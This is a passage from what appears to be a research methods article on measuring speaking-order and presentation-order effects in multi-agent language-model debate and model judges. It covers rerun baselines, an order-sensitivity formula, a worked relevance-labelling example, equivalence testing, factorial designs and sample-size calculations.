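Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for a baseline. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o at that setting on GPQA Diamond, one of the tests Xu and colleagues used, and 22.4% of pairs of answers from identical calls disagreed. The models Xu and colleagues tested may be more or less consistent, and only reruns would show which.

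Judges also vary when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on repeat runs, and one of them changed 56% on a single question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports both repeatability and position effects for 14 judges. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 2.0% of items when the two answers swapped places. Its individual runs matched its own majority verdict 98.9% of the time, so two runs without a swap would disagree on at most about 2.2% of items, and the swap has no detectable effect beyond that. GPT-4o mini changed 38.0% of its verdicts after the swap, while two runs without one would disagree on at most about 12%, so most of its changes come from position. *JudgeSense* (2026) cites a study of safety rubrics that makes a similar correction, counting changed verdicts only where they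 exceed the judge's own variation.

The remedy determines what a researcher has to rerun. To test a new presentation order, the researcher shows the reader the same finished messages again in the new order. To test a new speaking order, the researcher has to generate the whole debate again, because chance differences in early messages affect later ones.

The baseline also needs identical wording, because even a slightly different instruction could make an order effect appear or disappear. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues gave it its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider.

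### What order sensitivity can hide

A small order sensitivity can conceal a large shift in the odds. Suppose side A wins a question with probability *p* in one order and *p*′ in the other. Two debates in the first order have different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the second order has the same formula with *p*′. One debate in each order gives different winners with probability *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves

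order sensitivity = (*p* − *p*′)².

If changing the order moves A's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the winner changes in 52% of reordered pairs and 48% of rerun pairs. The order sensitivity is only four points, although A's chance of winning moved by 20. Across a whole set of questions, an average of four points could mean a 20-point shift on every question or a complete reversal on 4% of them. Running each question several times in each order would help distinguish these cases, because the researcher could estimate A's chance of winning separately for each order (*p* and *p*′).

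The formula also shows why both orders need reruns. Suppose A wins half the time in the first order and always in the second. Reordering changes the winner in 50% of pairs, and so does rerunning the first order. A researcher who reran only the first order would wrongly conclude that order has no effect. Rerunning the second order never changes the winner, so the average baseline across both orders is 25%, which is 25 points below the rate for reordering. Ok and colleagues repeated only one of their four orders, so their estimate for GPT-6 Luna could be off in either direction.

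### A worked example with 676 labels

In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) used debate to decide whether a passage answers a search query. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B start with opposite stances on whether the passage is relevant and debate for up to two rounds. If they agree, the program accepts their label; otherwise a person decides.

Ban and colleagues tested for order effects by rerunning the debates with the starting stances swapped. The table shows the 676 cases they compared.

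| | Irrelevant when the "irrelevant" stance came first | Relevant when the "irrelevant" stance came first |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant when the "relevant" stance came first** | 393 | 14 |
| **Relevant when the "relevant" stance came first** | 8 | 261 |

The label stayed the same in 654 cases and changed in 22. In 14 of those 22, the label matched the second agent's starting stance both times, and in the other eight it matched the first agent's. If neither position had an advantage, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would be about 0.29 (exact two-sided test). Ban and colleagues concluded that the outcomes have no first-speaker bias.

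The test found no significant direction, but with only 22 changes it was unlikely to detect one. At least 17 of the changes would have to go the same way for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If the second stance really won 70% of changes, a test of this size would find a significant result only about 31% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the second stance's share runs from about 41% to 83%, which includes both no advantage and a very large one.

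Showing that two conditions are practically the same takes a different kind of test, called an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely inside the margin, the researcher can call the conditions equivalent at the 5% level. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards could be made wide enough for almost any result to count as equivalent.

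The label matched the second agent's starting stance in 682 of 1,352 debates, or 50.4%, with a 90% interval from about 49.9% to 51.0%. This result would have passed if Ban and colleagues had set a margin of two points around 50%, but not if they had set a margin of half a point. The average advantage of either position is therefore small in these debates, mainly because so few labels changed.

Passing an equivalence test would not explain the 22 changes. If a rerun without the swap also changed about 22 labels, the swap probably did nothing. If it changed none, the swap caused all 22, and its effects mostly cancelled out. Ban and colleagues report no such rerun for this comparison. They also counted only cases in which the agents agreed, so the 22 leaves out any case that got a label in one order and went to a person in the other. The share sent to a person was 3.8% with the "relevant" stance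 first and 4.4% with the "irrelevant" stance first.

The experiment also doesn't test speaking order, because both agents write each round after reading only the previous one. The swap changes which agent holds which stance and which stance the prompt lists first. The results therefore can't contradict the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues found in sequential debate.

### A factorial experiment

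Redrawing the speaking order each round and alternating the view of the transcript address different problems, and a designer might use both. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the two on the same questions.

| | Chronological view | Alternating views |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed speaking order** | Neither remedy | New views only |
| **Order redrawn each round** | New speaking orders only | Both remedies |

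A fifth condition, simultaneous debate, serves as a reference for how much order sensitivity remains when no agent sees what the others say in the same round.

In research on model judging, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) crossed two answer orders with three scoring rubrics, testing the same pairs of answers under six conditions. *Debate-to-Detect* varied the speaking order and the names of the sides in two separate experiments, which can show each effect alone but not whether one changes the other.

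For three agents and four rounds, each question could go through the following steps in every condition:

1. The program draws a schedule of speaking orders, X. In the fixed conditions, X uses one order throughout, such as ABC. In the redrawn conditions, it has a new order for each round.
2. It creates a second schedule, Y, by reversing the order within every round of X.
3. It runs two debates with X and two with Y.
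4. In the conditions with alternating views, it draws the starting view at random for each question and uses it in all four debates.

The two debates with the same schedule provide the rerun baseline, and comparing X with Y shows the effect of reordering. In the simultaneous condition, X and Y set only the order of the messages in the prompt. Every debate should run for all four rounds, because stopping early would leave some debates without a second speaking order or view.

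The program should save every agent's answer after each round. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, the order effect had faded by the closing statements, so a test of only those statements would have missed it. The seat measures also require a record of who spoke first in the first round and who spoke last in the final round, because "the first speaker" is ambiguous once the order changes between rounds.

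The effect of each remedy is the difference it makes on average across both settings of the other. The interaction measures whether they work differently together. If *S* is the order sensitivity in a condition, then

interaction = (*S* both remedies − *S* new orders only) − (*S* new views only − *S* neither remedy).

In an invented example, order sensitivity is 12 points with neither remedy, 9 when only the transcript view varies, 8 when only the speaking order varies and 3 when both vary. The interaction is (3 − 8) − (9 − 12) = −2, so varying the view removes two more points when the speaking order also varies. A positive interaction would mean that each remedy works less well when combined with the other. That could happen if reversing the transcript strengthens a first-speaker advantage, as it can when readers favour the end of the text.

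The researcher should estimate the same interaction for both accuracy and influence. A remedy might make answers more stable by suppressing useful corrections, and the researcher could detect this only by measuring accuracy.

A good test also includes a low-compute control without debate. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. When the copies disagreed, each reconsidered its answer without seeing the others' replies, and the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time. When they read the others' answers and reasoning instead, accuracy was the same, but the debate used 57% more tokens. If a debate with the remedy is no more accurate than a vote after private reconsideration, fixing its order effects may not be worthwhile.

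### How many debates

To detect a seat that wins 55% of debates instead of 50%, a researcher needs about 780 independent debates. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. The calculation is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, 0.25 is the variance of a single evenly matched win or loss, and 0.05 is the departure from one half. Showing that a remedy works takes slightly more debates, because the researcher has to rule out an advantage in both directions.

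| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a departure of this size from 50% | about 780 | about 4,900 |
| Show equivalence within this margin, if the true rate is 50% | about 860 | about 5,350 |

The debates need to be independent. Suppose a researcher takes 98 questions, assigns each one a single speaking order and runs it eight times. That makes 784 debates, but the side with the easier case will tend to win all eight debates on a question. If the correlation between debates on the same question is 0.3, the win rate in each group of eight has 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times the variance it would have if the debates were independent. The 784 debates then provide only about as much information as 250 independent ones.

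When each question is debated in both speaking orders, a question where the same side wins both debates gives each seat one win and adds no noise to the comparison between seats. Detecting a five-point departure from a 50% win rate therefore takes about 780 × *F* questions, where *F* is the share of questions whose winning side changes when the order is swapped. If *F* is 20%, about 160 questions and 320 debates are enough.

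The same share limits how large a seat advantage can be. The win rate can't differ from 50% by more than *F*/2, so if only 5% of winners change, the largest possible difference is 2.5 points. *F* may often be low in some debates. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that between 92.2% and 96.6% of debaters' final choices matched their first ones. If agents rarely change their answers, presentation order can't change many outcomes, and a study designed to find a five-point advantage would find nothing. In sequential debate, however, later speakers' first answers may already depend on what they have read, so order could still have a large effect even if few answers change during the debate.

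In a design with four equal conditions, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many questions. The design above has five conditions with four debates each, or 20 debates and 240 messages per question. With 200 questions, that is 4,000 debates and 48,000 messages. A small pilot would show how often outcomes change and how much they vary between reruns, which determines whether 200 questions are enough.

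To calculate confidence intervals, the researcher can resample whole questions, keeping all 20 debates on each question together. Hao and colleagues did this with 20,000 resamples, keeping together the five agents that answered each question. These intervals apply to new questions, but not to new models. Ok and colleagues resampled whole models when they compared remedies across 41 of them. The 40 cells in Xu and colleagues' experiment came from ten teams that shared two strong models, so they provide less evidence about other strong models than 40 independent cells would.

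### What else might change with the order

A later speaker has more to answer and may write more, so if the judge favours long messages, the later seat will win more often. A word limit reduces the difference in length. Adjusting for length in the analysis is riskier because it can remove part of the order effect. This happens if speaking later causes an agent to write more and the extra text wins the debate. The researcher can report results with and without the adjustment.

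If a model always speaks in the same position, a better model will make its position look better. Using copies of one model avoids this but doesn't show what happens when a weak agent speaks before a strong one. When a test uses different models, each should speak in every position equally often on the same questions.

Labels such as "Answer A" or "Agent 1" can attract votes on their own. In the relevance debates, the swap changed both which named agent held each stance and where the stance appeared in the prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of position. The program should assign labels independently of speaking order, so that the first speaker is Agent 1 in half the debates and Agent 2 in the other half.

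The topic has to stay the same when the order changes, which it did not in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues. Running every question in every order being compared keeps the topic constant.

An agent can speak last in one round and first in the next only if the program redraws the speaking order. These double turns, rather than the new orders, could therefore cause a difference between the redrawn and fixed conditions. If the program forbids double turns, it has to do so in both X and its reversal, Y. After a round in the order ABC, the next round can then only be ABC, ACB or BAC, since any other order creates a double turn in X or Y. This restriction makes the positions less random, so the researcher could also run a version that allows double turns and compare the two.
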